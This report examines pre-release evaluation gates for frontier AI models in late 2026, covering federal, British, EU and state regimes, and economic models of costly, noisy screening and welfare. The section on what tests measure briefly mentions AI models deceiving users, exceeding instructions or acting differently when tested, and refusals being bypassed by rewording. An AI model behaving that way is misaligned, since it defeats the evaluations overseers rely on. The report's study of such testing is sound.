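# Pre-release evaluation of frontier AI models: its effect on how many are released and on welfare

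## What evaluation gates are and what is being asked

A pre-release evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside party runs on an AI model before customers can use it. Frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence when they are released, get the most testing. An evaluation acts as a gate when its result can delay, restrict or stop the release. In 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before public release, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The number of gates has since grown, and by December 2026 a new model from an American developer may face the company's own tests, two kinds of federal review and a review by a British institute, as well as legal duties in Europe and several US states. All of this takes money or time, and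 any test can give a wrong result.

### What the tests measure and what can follow

Most evaluations of frontier models cover four subjects. Cyberattack tests measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, or break into a network built for the test. Biological and chemical tests measure how far the model could help someone make a weapon. Testers can't have people make real weapons, so they use indirect measures, such as difficult questions about laboratory procedure, or trials that compare people working with the model against people working without it. Behavioural tests check whether a model working by itself deceives its users, goes beyond its instructions, or acts differently when there are signs of a test. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get round the refusals and filters that the developer has added to limit users' access to the model's abilities.

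Testing a model's abilities requires a different version of the model than testing its safeguards. A model that refuses to write attack code looks harmless in a cyber test until somebody finds a wording that gets past the refusal. Developers therefore often give government testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Whoever decides on the release has to weigh both kinds of result, because a high score on the version without full safeguards doesn't prove that the released product would be dangerous, and reliable refusals don't show that the model lacks the ability.

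A developer may release a model on schedule or delay it, typically to add safeguards and test again. It may also restrict access. Anthropic at first gave its model Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security vulnerabilities, and later released a public version with extra guardrails, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Or the developer may refuse to release the model at all. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

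### Threshold, accuracy and cost

People who call for "stricter testing" may mean that models should have to reach a higher score, that tests should better distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, or that there should be more testing. These changes can have opposite effects on the number of models released.

Suppose that developers build 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe, and that a gate stops 15 of the dangerous ones and 20 of the safe ones. The five dangerous models that get through are misses, and the 20 safe models it stops are false alarms. Sixty-five models reach the market. The table compares this starting point with three changes, each made on its own. All the figures are invented.

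| Gate | Models built | Misses | False alarms | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5 | 20 | 65 |
| Higher threshold, same test | 100 | 2 | 38 | 44 |
| More accurate test | 100 | 2 | 8 | 74 |
| Same test, higher cost | 80 | 4 | 16 | 52 |

The threshold is the result that a model must reach to pass. Raising it cuts the misses from five to two, but it also adds 18 false alarms and leaves far fewer models on the market, because the test is no better at telling the two kinds of model apart. Accuracy is how closely the result tracks what the test is meant to measure. A more accurate test achieves the same two misses with fewer false alarms than before, and more models are released. In the last row, the verdicts are the same but the test is more expensive, so 20 developers who would have built a model decide that it is no longer profitable.

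The rise from 65 to 74 depends on the numbers chosen. Most of the models in the example are safe, and the original gate stopped many of them by mistake. If the original gate had let nearly everything through, or if most of the models had been dangerous, a more accurate test would have reduced the number of releases. In practice, accuracy, cost and the threshold tend to change together, since a better test usually costs more and a regulator that has one may well move the threshold. This is a large part of why it is hard to infer the effect of "testing" on releases from any single episode.

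In economics, a fixed cost is one that a firm pays however many customers it gets, such as the cost of training a model or testing it before release. Free entry means that only cost keeps new firms out, so firms keep joining a market until the next one could expect only to break even. Under free entry, a more expensive test first keeps out the firms that expected to barely break even, so fewer products are released.

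Buyers then lose variety, the number of distinct products on sale. Variety has a value of its own because needs differ, and a model that suits a games studio may serve a hospital badly. But buyers can gain from selection, the process by which better products survive and worse ones drop out. A gate that sorts well leaves them with a smaller but better set to choose from.

Welfare is the total of what everyone gains and loses: buyers' benefits beyond the price they pay, firms' earnings beyond their costs, and externalities, which are effects on people who neither make nor buy the product. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a water utility, for example, the households without water bear a loss that is not part of the developer's costs. The welfare effect of having fewer models therefore depends on which models are missing and how they would have affected outsiders.

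### The gates in December 2026

The oldest gates are the developers' own, set out in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three work in much the same way. The company names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and ties its safeguards, or the release itself, to the results. It pays for the testing, decides how long it lasts and makes the final decision, and it can stop a release outright, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company judging the results is also harmed by any delay. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times article of 29 September, one day after OpenAI announced that it would withhold the model. According to the article, staff had warned that the company's tests were poorly supervised, and executives had brushed the warnings aside so that releases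 wouldn't be late.

The main federal testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) dates its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, in classified settings when needed. NIST reports that by 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The government conducts and pays for the testing, while the developer supplies the model and staff time to support the work. The announcement sets no standard length for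 a test. CAISI cannot block a release. The agreements are meant to give the government information and lead developers to make voluntary improvements. Gizmodo reports that a White House directive has since limited CAISI's role.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, opened another channel, run by the security agencies, for reviewing models' cyberattack capability. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so developers can decline the review, and those that take part still make their own release decisions.

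Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that those 30 days run before release to "other trusted partners", a group that the order does not define and that developers are to select together with the government. News reports commonly describe the window as running before public release, which comes later. The added wait for ordinary customers could therefore exceed 30 days, though a developer that would have tested for a month anyway may lose no time.

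An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Accounts agree that it was cut to 30 days but differ on whether the draft was binding. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes the 90 days as voluntary too, whereas The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the draft's testing mandatory.

According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials met the August deadline for finishing the framework that puts the order into practice. They showed it only to invited companies. Axios expected it to cover the terms of government access, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign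 Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Mingyan Liu makes a more technical complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside party with the right expertise can catch mistakes, and there are no public criteria for selecting trusted partners. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models as third parties, and concedes that this would take more time and resources, but considers the amount manageable. The benchmark and the threshold are both classified, so outsiders cannot count false alarms or misses, which makes the gate's accuracy very hard to judge.

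Participation is voluntary, but staying out may have consequences. Levi and colleagues warn that developers who do so may be at a disadvantage in government contracting, early access to federal cybersecurity resources and the selection of trusted partners. Developers who take part have to wait out the window, and Levi and colleagues add that they will need staff with security clearances and release schedules that allow for it. The government also has stronger powers outside the framework. Forlini reports that in June it used export controls, which do not depend on any pre-release agreement, to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market temporarily.

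Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. The British government funds it, developers take part voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies review new models before the institute tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model to the institute. The administration soon reversed its position, and by 11 October developers were free to share models with the institute before release, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Making one government wait for the other to finish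 testing lengthens the delay before release, because the two testing periods add up, whereas simultaneous tests take only as long as the slower one.

In the United States, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies also signed an accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to set up robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open the possibility of legislation. It adds that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. On 3 December the administration's task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines, including the end of the month for hiring the auditors,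 according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These auditors examine a company's controls rather than a particular model, so the accord is not yet an evaluation gate in the strict sense. It would become one if a company refused to release models that its auditor had not cleared.

The same holds for the task force's demand in October that companies disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, described this as an obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It was then just starting its work, with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reports do not delay the current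 model, though they can change what happens to the next one.

The European Union has gone furthest in making evaluation a legal duty. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The developer runs the evaluation and pays for it. The Act sets no fixed waiting period, and no official has to approve the model before it goes on sale. However, the European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power to block a model applies mainly after release, but a developer has to consider it when deciding whether to launch in Europe.

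California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Latham & Watkins note that New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill SB 315 use the same threshold. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the framework can set a low standard. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The developer pays for this work and chooses how long to spend on it. The state can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not let it hold a model back.

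According to Lau and colleagues, California has since created a certification scheme for independent AI evaluators and a state register of AI auditors, through two laws (SB 813 and AB 1405) that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Florida is going further by seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeds, the gate will come before training instead of before release.

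Congress has considered national rules but has not adopted them. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan bill of 4 June 2026, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 23 July its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger one, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its duties scale with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They do not include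 obtaining a licence to release a model. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Under all these arrangements, the developer of a frontier model in the United States still decides whether to release it, unless the government uses something like export controls. If gates change the number of models, they do so mostly by influencing how developers decide whether a model is worth building given the cost of testing it, and what to do about a bad result.

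### The two questions

The questions are whether evaluation gates reduce the number of frontier models that developers release, and whether making the gates more accurate leaves society better off. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. A gate might reduce the number of releases and raise welfare, if the unreleased models would have harmed outsiders. It might also leave the number unchanged but do harm by passing the wrong models.

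"The number released" can also mean several things: models attempted, models finished, models released to some users, or models released to all. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September 2026, it reduced the number attempted. GPT-6.1 Astra was finished but not released. Mythos, in its first months, was released to some users but not to the public. An expensive test mainly reduces the number of models attempted, since developers can foresee the expense before they start. A failed test comes too late to change that number, but it widens the gap between models finished and models released. The trusted-partner stage in Executive Order 14409 would lead to more models being released to a few users first. Whether there are then fewer public releases, or the same number some weeks later, depends on how many of those models go on to a general release.

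## Economic theory: how costly, noisy screening changes which firms enter and how many

The invented example above assumed that a costlier test would remove 20 of the 100 models. In practice, how many firms such a test would keep out, and whether buyers would be worse off, depends on how firms respond to it. *Gatekeeping, Selection, and Welfare* (Del Prato and Zacchia, 2026) models that response. In the model, firms learn a little about their prospects, decide whether to pay for an expensive screening stage, and only afterwards find out how good their business is. The main result is that more accurate screening can make society poorer, because it uses up resources and leaves buyers with fewer products.

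The model is meant for settings such as licensing, bank stress tests and drug trials, not AI. Each firm receives a signal about how profitable it will be and decides for itself whether to continue, and nobody outside the market can be harmed. An AI evaluation usually measures danger, and a government sometimes helps decide what happens next. The model therefore describes the economic costs of screening much better than the reasons for it.

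### Variety and the number of firms

The model builds on two older ones. In *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), Dixit and Stiglitz asked whether a free market supplies the right number of products. Every product has a fixed set-up cost, so making a few products in large quantities saves resources but gives buyers less variety. They capture the taste for variety by observing that someone who is equally happy with one unit of either of two goods will usually prefer half a unit of each.

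Their market has monopolistic competition, in which many firms each sell a distinct product and entry is free. In the main case, buyers substitute between any two products at one constant rate. Economists call these CES preferences, for "constant elasticity of substitution", and write the rate as σ (sigma), which is greater than one. A high σ means the products are close substitutes. Every firm then charges the same percentage markup, setting its price at σ/(σ − 1) times the cost of making one more unit. If σ is 4, the price is a third above that cost.

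The value of σ also determines how much variety adds to welfare. If all products are equally good, welfare is proportional to the number of products raised to the power 1/(σ − 1). Doubling the number of products then doubles welfare if σ is 2, but raises it by only 26% if σ is 4 and 19% if σ is 5.

Dixit and Stiglitz showed that with CES preferences, free entry produces as many firms as a planner would choose if every firm had to cover its own costs. A planner who could use taxes to cover firms' losses would want more firms, each of the same size. Many economists had assumed that free entry produces too many products, each on too small a scale.

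### Firms that differ in quality

All the firms in that model are equally good, so testing them would reveal no differences. Melitz (2003), in *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity*, let firms differ in productivity. A firm pays an entry cost that it can't recover and then learns its productivity, φ (phi). Melitz treats higher productivity as a lower cost of production, but notes that it can equally mean better quality at the same cost. A firm that produces also pays a fixed cost, f, each period. It stays in business until an outside shock forces it out, which happens with probability δ (delta) each period.

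Firms with low productivity can't cover the running cost, so they leave at once. The lowest productivity at which a firm breaks even is the productivity cutoff, φ*. A firm above the cutoff earns, in each period,

π(φ) = f × [(φ/φ*)^(σ−1) − 1].

A firm at the cutoff φ* earns nothing. When more good firms enter, φ* rises, and a firm with a given φ earns less. Entry continues until a newcomer's expected lifetime profit, allowing for the chance that it fails immediately, equals the entry cost.

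Welfare then depends on the number of operating firms, M, and on their average productivity, φ̃:

W = ((σ − 1)/σ) × M^(1/(σ−1)) × φ̃.

The average gives more weight to firms that sell more. A policy that reduces M can still benefit buyers if it raises φ̃ enough. Melitz used the model to study trade, where competition for exports pushes out the weakest domestic firms and moves sales to better ones.

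### Adding a gate

Del Prato and Zacchia split Melitz's single entry cost into two, with a decision in between. A firm goes through these steps:

1. It pays an experimentation cost, f_n, and sees a signal, θ (theta), of its productivity. The signal is noisy, so a firm with a good signal may turn out badly.
2. If the signal is at least θ*, the firm pays an activation cost, f_b(ρ). If not, it gives up, having lost only f_n.
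3. It learns its true productivity, φ.
4. It produces if φ is at least φ*, and otherwise leaves.

The signal's accuracy, ρ (rho), lies between 0 and 1. In the solved version of the model, θ and φ both follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and ρ is the correlation between their logarithms. At 0 the signal is unrelated to productivity, and as ρ approaches 1 the signal comes closer to revealing productivity exactly. The activation cost includes verification, documents and data collection, and it rises or stays the same as ρ increases. A screening regime consists of an accuracy and its activation cost.

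The timing is odd because greater accuracy improves the signal a firm sees at step 1, but the firm pays for that accuracy at step 2, and only if it goes ahead. A firm that drops out after a bad signal therefore gets an accurate warning without paying for it. An AI developer that commissions an evaluation, by contrast, usually bears the cost whatever the result.

Two conditions fix the outcome. The activation condition says that a firm whose signal is exactly θ* is indifferent between going on and giving up:

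π̃(θ*)/δ = f_b(ρ).

Here π̃(θ) is the profit per period that a firm with signal θ can expect, allowing for the chance that it will learn it is unproductive and leave. Dividing by δ turns this into expected lifetime profit. If δ is 0.1, for example, a firm lasts ten periods on average.

The free-entry condition says that seeing a signal is worth what it costs. Let P be the share of firms whose signal reaches θ*, and V the average lifetime profit that those firms can expect. Then

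P × [V − f_b(ρ)] = f_n.

Del Prato and Zacchia prove that exactly one pair of cutoffs, θ* and φ*, satisfies both conditions (their Proposition 1).

Competing investors who can see the signal might pay the activation cost instead of the firm, in return for a share of profits, and the paper shows that the same firms would then go ahead. A regulator could also enforce the signal cutoff by law, but a legal threshold equal to θ* would change nothing, since firms below it would have given up anyway.

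### When accuracy costs more than it is worth

Raising accuracy has two effects in this model. Firms make fewer mistakes about whether to go ahead, which improves the firms that survive. But each firm that does go ahead uses up more labour on verification, labour that could have gone into setting up other firms or making goods. The authors' Corollary 1 puts the comparison in one line:

d log W/dρ = [1/(σ − 1)] × (S′/S − B′/B).

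S is the average contribution to welfare of an attempt at entry, through the firm it may lead to. B is the labour the economy uses per attempt, including any later activation and production. The primes mark the change in each as ρ increases. So welfare rises with accuracy if S grows by a larger percentage than B, and falls if B grows by more.

The selection term S counts failed attempts as zero, so it is not the average quality of the surviving firms. A stricter signal cutoff can reduce S even when it improves the quality of the survivors, because fewer attempts produce a survivor.

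The corollary doesn't establish which side is larger. Proposition 3 shows that for any two levels of accuracy, there is a continuously rising cost schedule that makes welfare lower at the higher level, even though the cost never exceeds a finite limit.

The proof takes any modest activation cost for the lower accuracy. It then shows that, at any fixed accuracy, welfare shrinks towards zero as the activation cost grows without limit. Some finite cost is therefore high enough to push welfare at the higher accuracy below welfare at the lower one. The proof assigns that cost to the higher accuracy and joins the two points with a straight line.

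The proposition rules out the assumption that a more accurate gate must be an improvement whatever it costs. The proof uses a cost schedule chosen to produce a bad case. It would work just as well if one test were useless and the other nearly perfect, because the better test can always be made expensive enough. Whether any real test is that expensive depends on actual costs, which the proposition doesn't address.

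Del Prato and Zacchia illustrate the result with a calibration, a version of the model with numbers filled in. They set σ to 2, the running cost f to 0.15, the experimentation cost f_n to 0.005 and δ to 0.1. The activation cost is

f_b(ρ) = 3 × (1 + 2ρ⁸).

All costs are measured in labour, and the economy's total labour supply is 1 per period. The activation cost is 3 × (1 + 2 × 0.0039), or about 3.02, at an accuracy of 0.5. It is about 5.36 at 0.89 and would be 9 at 1. Welfare is highest at an accuracy of about 0.89. Above that, average productivity keeps rising, but the number of firms falls fast enough to reduce welfare.

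Much of this comes from the eighth power, which makes extra accuracy add very little to the activation cost at low levels and a great deal near the top. An extra 0.01 of accuracy adds less than 0.004 to the cost when ρ is 0.5, about 0.21 when it is 0.89, and 0.48 when it is close to 1. The exercise is meant as an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any particular industry.

### Why the market's own cutoff is efficient

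In this model, accurate screening can make society poorer even though firms respond to it efficiently. For any given accuracy and cost of screening, firms go ahead in exactly the cases in which a planner would want them to. The outcome is constrained-efficient, meaning that a planner with the same information and costs could not do better, so a tax or subsidy can't help.

A new firm affects other people in two ways that it ignores. Buyers gain from the extra variety, and because the firm can't capture all of that gain in its price, this effect alone would lead to too few firms. The firm also takes much of its revenue from customers who would otherwise have bought from its rivals, and their lost profit alone would mean there were too many firms. Under CES preferences, the two effects cancel exactly.

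A small example, derived here from the standard CES formulas, illustrates this. Suppose that σ is 4, so that each firm has a quarter of its revenue left after the cost of making its goods. A newcomer with revenue of 120 has 30 left, which just covers its fixed costs of 30.

Buyers gain 120/(σ − 1), or 40, from the new product. Its rivals lose 120 in sales, and with them 30 in profit. The rivals' owners are also buyers, and they spend less when their income falls, which reduces firms' profits by a further 10 over all the rounds of reduced spending. The total loss is 40, the same as the gain. A newcomer therefore makes society better off if it earns a profit, worse off if it makes a loss, and neither if it just breaks even.

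Del Prato and Zacchia reach the same conclusion for the activation decision. The social value of activating one more firm with signal θ has the same sign as π̃(θ)/δ − f_b(ρ), which is also the firm's expected gain, so the planner and the firm choose the same cutoff. A Pigouvian tax, one set equal to the harm that a decision does to others, should therefore be zero. A subsidy for activation would bring in firms that cost more than they are worth, while a tax or a higher legal threshold would keep out some that are worth their cost.

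The result extends earlier work on Melitz's model. Dhingra and Morrow's 2012 working paper, *The Impact of Integration on Productivity and Welfare Distortions Under Monopolistic Competition*, showed that the market is efficient when the elasticity of demand is constant (CES preferences), even though every firm charges more than its average cost. The published version, *Monopolistic competition and optimum product diversity under firm heterogeneity* (2019), explains that differences in productivity create two new problems, since the wrong firms may survive or the right firms may produce the wrong amounts. Neither happens with CES preferences, because an equal markup on every product leaves relative prices undistorted, but both can happen with other preferences.

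Their result takes firms' information and the cost of entry as given. Del Prato and Zacchia add a stage at which firms must decide based on a noisy signal, show that this decision is also efficient, and then vary the signal's accuracy and the cost of entry. No tax improves on the market within a given screening regime, but one regime can be much worse than another, and only replacing the regime will fix that.

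### A simpler condition

Comparing the regimes is easier than it appears from Corollary 1. This report derives the steps in this subsection and the next from the published equations.

The equations are consistent if δ is read as the rate at which firms exit. Del Prato and Zacchia let δ also include time preference (people's preference for having money sooner), but they use it to calculate how many firms leave each period, which requires δ to be the exit rate alone. Melitz leaves out time preference and notes that, with it, total profits would no longer equal total spending on entry.

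In the published resource equation, the labour available per operating firm equals average revenue, minus average profit, plus the cost of all the experiments and activations behind each operating firm. Free entry makes that set-up cost equal to average profit. The two cancel, which leaves

M = L/r̄,

where L is total labour and r̄ is average revenue. In this model average revenue equals σf × (φ̃/φ*)^(σ−1). Putting both into the welfare formula makes average productivity drop out:

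W = ((σ − 1)/σ) × (L/(σf))^(1/(σ−1)) × φ*.

Everything on the right except φ* is constant, so welfare is proportional to φ*, the productivity at which a firm can just survive. Melitz and Redding (2014), in *Web Appendix to New Trade Models, New Welfare Implications*, derive the same formula for Melitz's original model, and adding the gate does not change it. When the cutoff is high, even a fairly productive firm can barely survive, because its competitors already give buyers a lot for their money.

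So accuracy raises welfare if it raises φ*. To see when it does, hold φ* still for a moment and ask whether a slightly more accurate signal makes entry more attractive. If so, more firms will enter, and competition will push φ* up until they only break even again. If entry becomes less attractive, φ* falls. A firm has already chosen its signal cutoff to suit itself, so a tiny shift in θ* makes no difference to its expected gain. That leaves two things to compare. A small increase in accuracy raises welfare exactly when

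marginal value of accuracy to an entrant > P × f_b′(ρ).

The left side is the increase in expected lifetime profit from better decisions at the gate, per firm that pays for a signal. The right side is the extra activation cost multiplied by the chance of paying it. Both amounts matter to a firm deciding whether to enter. If firms could choose between screening regimes before entering, they would choose the one best for society.

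In this model, greater accuracy can't do harm if it is free. Anyone with an accurate signal can add noise to it and use it as a less accurate one, so better information can't reduce a firm's expected earnings. Entry is therefore at least as attractive as before, and φ* can't fall. The harm in Proposition 3 comes entirely from the cost of accuracy.

The formula also gives a short proof that the market's signal cutoff is efficient. If a planner imposed a different signal cutoff and let firms enter freely, welfare would still be proportional to φ*, because the derivation doesn't rely on firms choosing the cutoff. Proposition 1 shows that the market's pair of cutoffs has the highest φ* of all pairs that satisfy free entry, so no other signal cutoff gives higher welfare.

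### The calibration worked through

The formula gives the results at each stage of the published calibration. The table scales each result so that its value at an accuracy of 0.5 is 100. The last row combines a perfect signal with the lowest activation cost in the schedule, to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of its cost.

| Accuracy | Activation cost | Firms that pay for a signal | Firms that activate | Firms operating | Average productivity | Welfare |
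|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.89 | 5.36 | 161 | 55 | 66 | 272 | 179 |
| 1 | 9 | 173 | 35 | 42 | 406 | 170 |
| 1 (cost held down) | 3 | 184 | 80 | 96 | 327 | 312 |

Welfare at perfect accuracy is only about 5% below its peak and 70% higher than at an accuracy of 0.5, even though the market has fewer than half as many firms. Judging accurate screening by the number of products alone would therefore greatly overstate its harm.

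The last two rows differ only in the cost of activation. Cutting it from 9 to 3 raises welfare from 170 to 312 and more than doubles the number of operating firms. In this example, making an accurate test cheaper raises welfare far more than finding the best compromise between accuracy and cost. Society would be better off with a test with an accuracy of 0.5 only if a perfect test cost at least about 20, nearly seven times as much.

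In Del Prato and Zacchia's calibration, the number of firms that pay for a first signal rises by 73% between an accuracy of 0.5 and perfect accuracy. This goes against their own account of a chilling effect on experimentation, in which the expected cost of verification discourages firms from paying for that signal. The signal is very cheap in the calibration, and greater accuracy makes it more useful, so more firms pay for it. Far fewer then go ahead at the next stage. Higher costs on their own do discourage experimentation, but only from 184 to 173, as the last two rows show.

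These figures depend on an unusual economy. A signal costs 0.005, while activation costs at least 3, or 600 times as much. At the best accuracy, only about one in 470 firms that see a signal decides to activate. Firms also differ enormously in productivity, so finding the rare excellent one is very valuable. And because σ is 2, losing half the products at a given average productivity would halve welfare. With other numbers the best accuracy could be higher or lower, so we can't use this calibration to locate it for any actual gate.

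### Fewer attempts, but not always fewer firms

Costlier screening can discourage entry without reducing the number of firms on the market. The clearest case is one in which screening only adds expense because its signal is uninformative. Every entrant then pays both costs, and the model becomes Melitz's original one with a higher entry cost. Suppose also that productivity follows a Pareto distribution, which is often used for the sizes of firms and cities and in which very high values are rare but not extremely rare. Its shape parameter, k, is larger when firms are more alike, and must exceed σ − 1.

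Melitz and Redding give formulas for the number of firms and for the productivity cutoff in this case. Combining them makes the entry cost cancel out of the number of operating firms:

M = L × (k − σ + 1)/(σkf).

The number of attempts, by contrast, is inversely proportional to the entry cost. If the cost doubles, half as many firms try.

For instance, suppose σ and k are both 4, and the entry cost is such that 1,000 firms try to enter and 100 succeed. If the cost doubles, only 500 firms try. With less competition, the productivity cutoff falls, and one firm in five succeeds instead of one in ten. Buyers still have 100 products to choose from, so counting the products on sale would not reveal any effect of the gate. But the average firm is 16% less productive, and welfare also falls by 16%.

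The cancellation is exact only with the Pareto distribution, and only if some entrants still fail, since otherwise there is no cutoff left to fall. With the lognormal distribution that Del Prato and Zacchia use, a higher entry cost reduces the number of operating firms. Average profit per firm then rises as the cutoff falls, according to a condition that Melitz gives, so a market of fixed size supports fewer firms. Raising the activation cost from 3 to 6 cuts attempts by 44% and operating firms by 32% when the signal is uninformative and the other values come from the calibration. With both distributions, attempts fall by more than the number of firms because the firms that still try are more likely to survive.

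The theory therefore predicts the number of attempts more firmly than the number of products. If a gate gets more expensive and no more accurate, fewer firms should try and welfare should fall. The effect on the number of products depends on how productivity is distributed, which is hard to observe for firms that never entered. If the gate also becomes more accurate, even the number of attempts may rise, as it does in the table.

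### The July 2026 revision

In July, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026) replaced the paper with a substantially different version, *Staged Entry*. *Staged Entry* keeps the two entry costs and the noisy signal but drops the results on accuracy. The setup cost no longer depends on ρ, and the new version omits both the statement that welfare can fall as screening gets more precise and the calibration that put the best accuracy at 0.89. Only the January version now supports those claims.

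The July version strengthens the efficiency result. In the January version, the planner could choose only which firms to activate and had to accept the number of firms that free entry produced. In July, the planner also controls how many firms experiment and how much each one produces, and still can't improve on the market. The proof no longer requires lognormal productivity, but it does require CES preferences and fixed entry costs. If entry costs depend on how many other firms enter, taxes or subsidies can improve on the market outcome.

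The revision also includes a calibration based on data from applications to start a business in the United States between 2010 and 2021. The estimated correlation between the signal and productivity is 0.64, but this measures how well the type of application predicts a firm's later success, not the accuracy of a regulator's test. About 49% of applicants pass the first stage, compared with roughly 0.2% at the highest accuracy in the January version. Del Prato and Zacchia now estimate that the first stage costs about 46 times a firm's quarterly running cost and the second about 11 times, whereas the second stage was the more expensive one before. They also set σ to 5, which makes variety much less valuable than in the earlier example.

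## Economic theory: what changes when a released product can harm outsiders

The efficiency result in Del Prato and Zacchia's model holds because a new firm affects other people only through the market. Misuse can cause harm outside the market, such as when a criminal uses a released AI model to break into a hospital's computers. When the theory includes such harm, too many firms go ahead if the decision is left to the market, and requiring models to pass an evaluation before release can be worthwhile even if it is expensive and reduces variety.

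### The planner's rule with outside harm

In the original model, a planner would activate a firm with signal θ if its expected lifetime profit exceeds the activation cost. Let h(θ) be the lifetime harm to outsiders that activating such a firm can be expected to cause, in the same units as profit. The planner should then activate the firm only if

π̃(θ)/δ − f_b(ρ) > h(θ).

The firm still compares the left side with zero. If its expected lifetime profit is 13, the activation cost is 10 and the expected harm is 5, the firm gains 3 by going ahead and society loses 2. A firm exactly at the market's cutoff expects to gain nothing, so any harm it does is a net loss to society. The market's cutoff is therefore too lax if firms near it do any harm.

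In principle, a charge can correct this. If the harm is treated as labour needed to repair the damage, and each firm pays for its own repairs for as long as it operates, the economy is the original one with a higher running cost, and the original efficiency result still applies. The right Pigouvian tax, which was zero without outside harm, now equals the harm. Del Prato and Zacchia show that a higher running cost raises both the signal cutoff and the productivity cutoff, so charging every firm the same amount would make both stages stricter.

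A regulator who can't collect such a charge might raise the signal cutoff instead. That helps if all firms are equally harmful, but it can fail if danger rises with capability. For example, the skill that lets a model find software bugs for a paying customer also helps an attacker. Del Prato and Zacchia prove that a single cutoff is the best rule if the social value of activating a firm never falls as its signal improves. That condition always holds with CES preferences and no outside harm, but outside harm breaks it wherever h(θ) rises faster than expected profit, as in the last row of this invented example.

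| Signal | Expected profit minus activation cost | Expected outside harm | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Fair | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Good | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Excellent | 10 | 14 | −4 |

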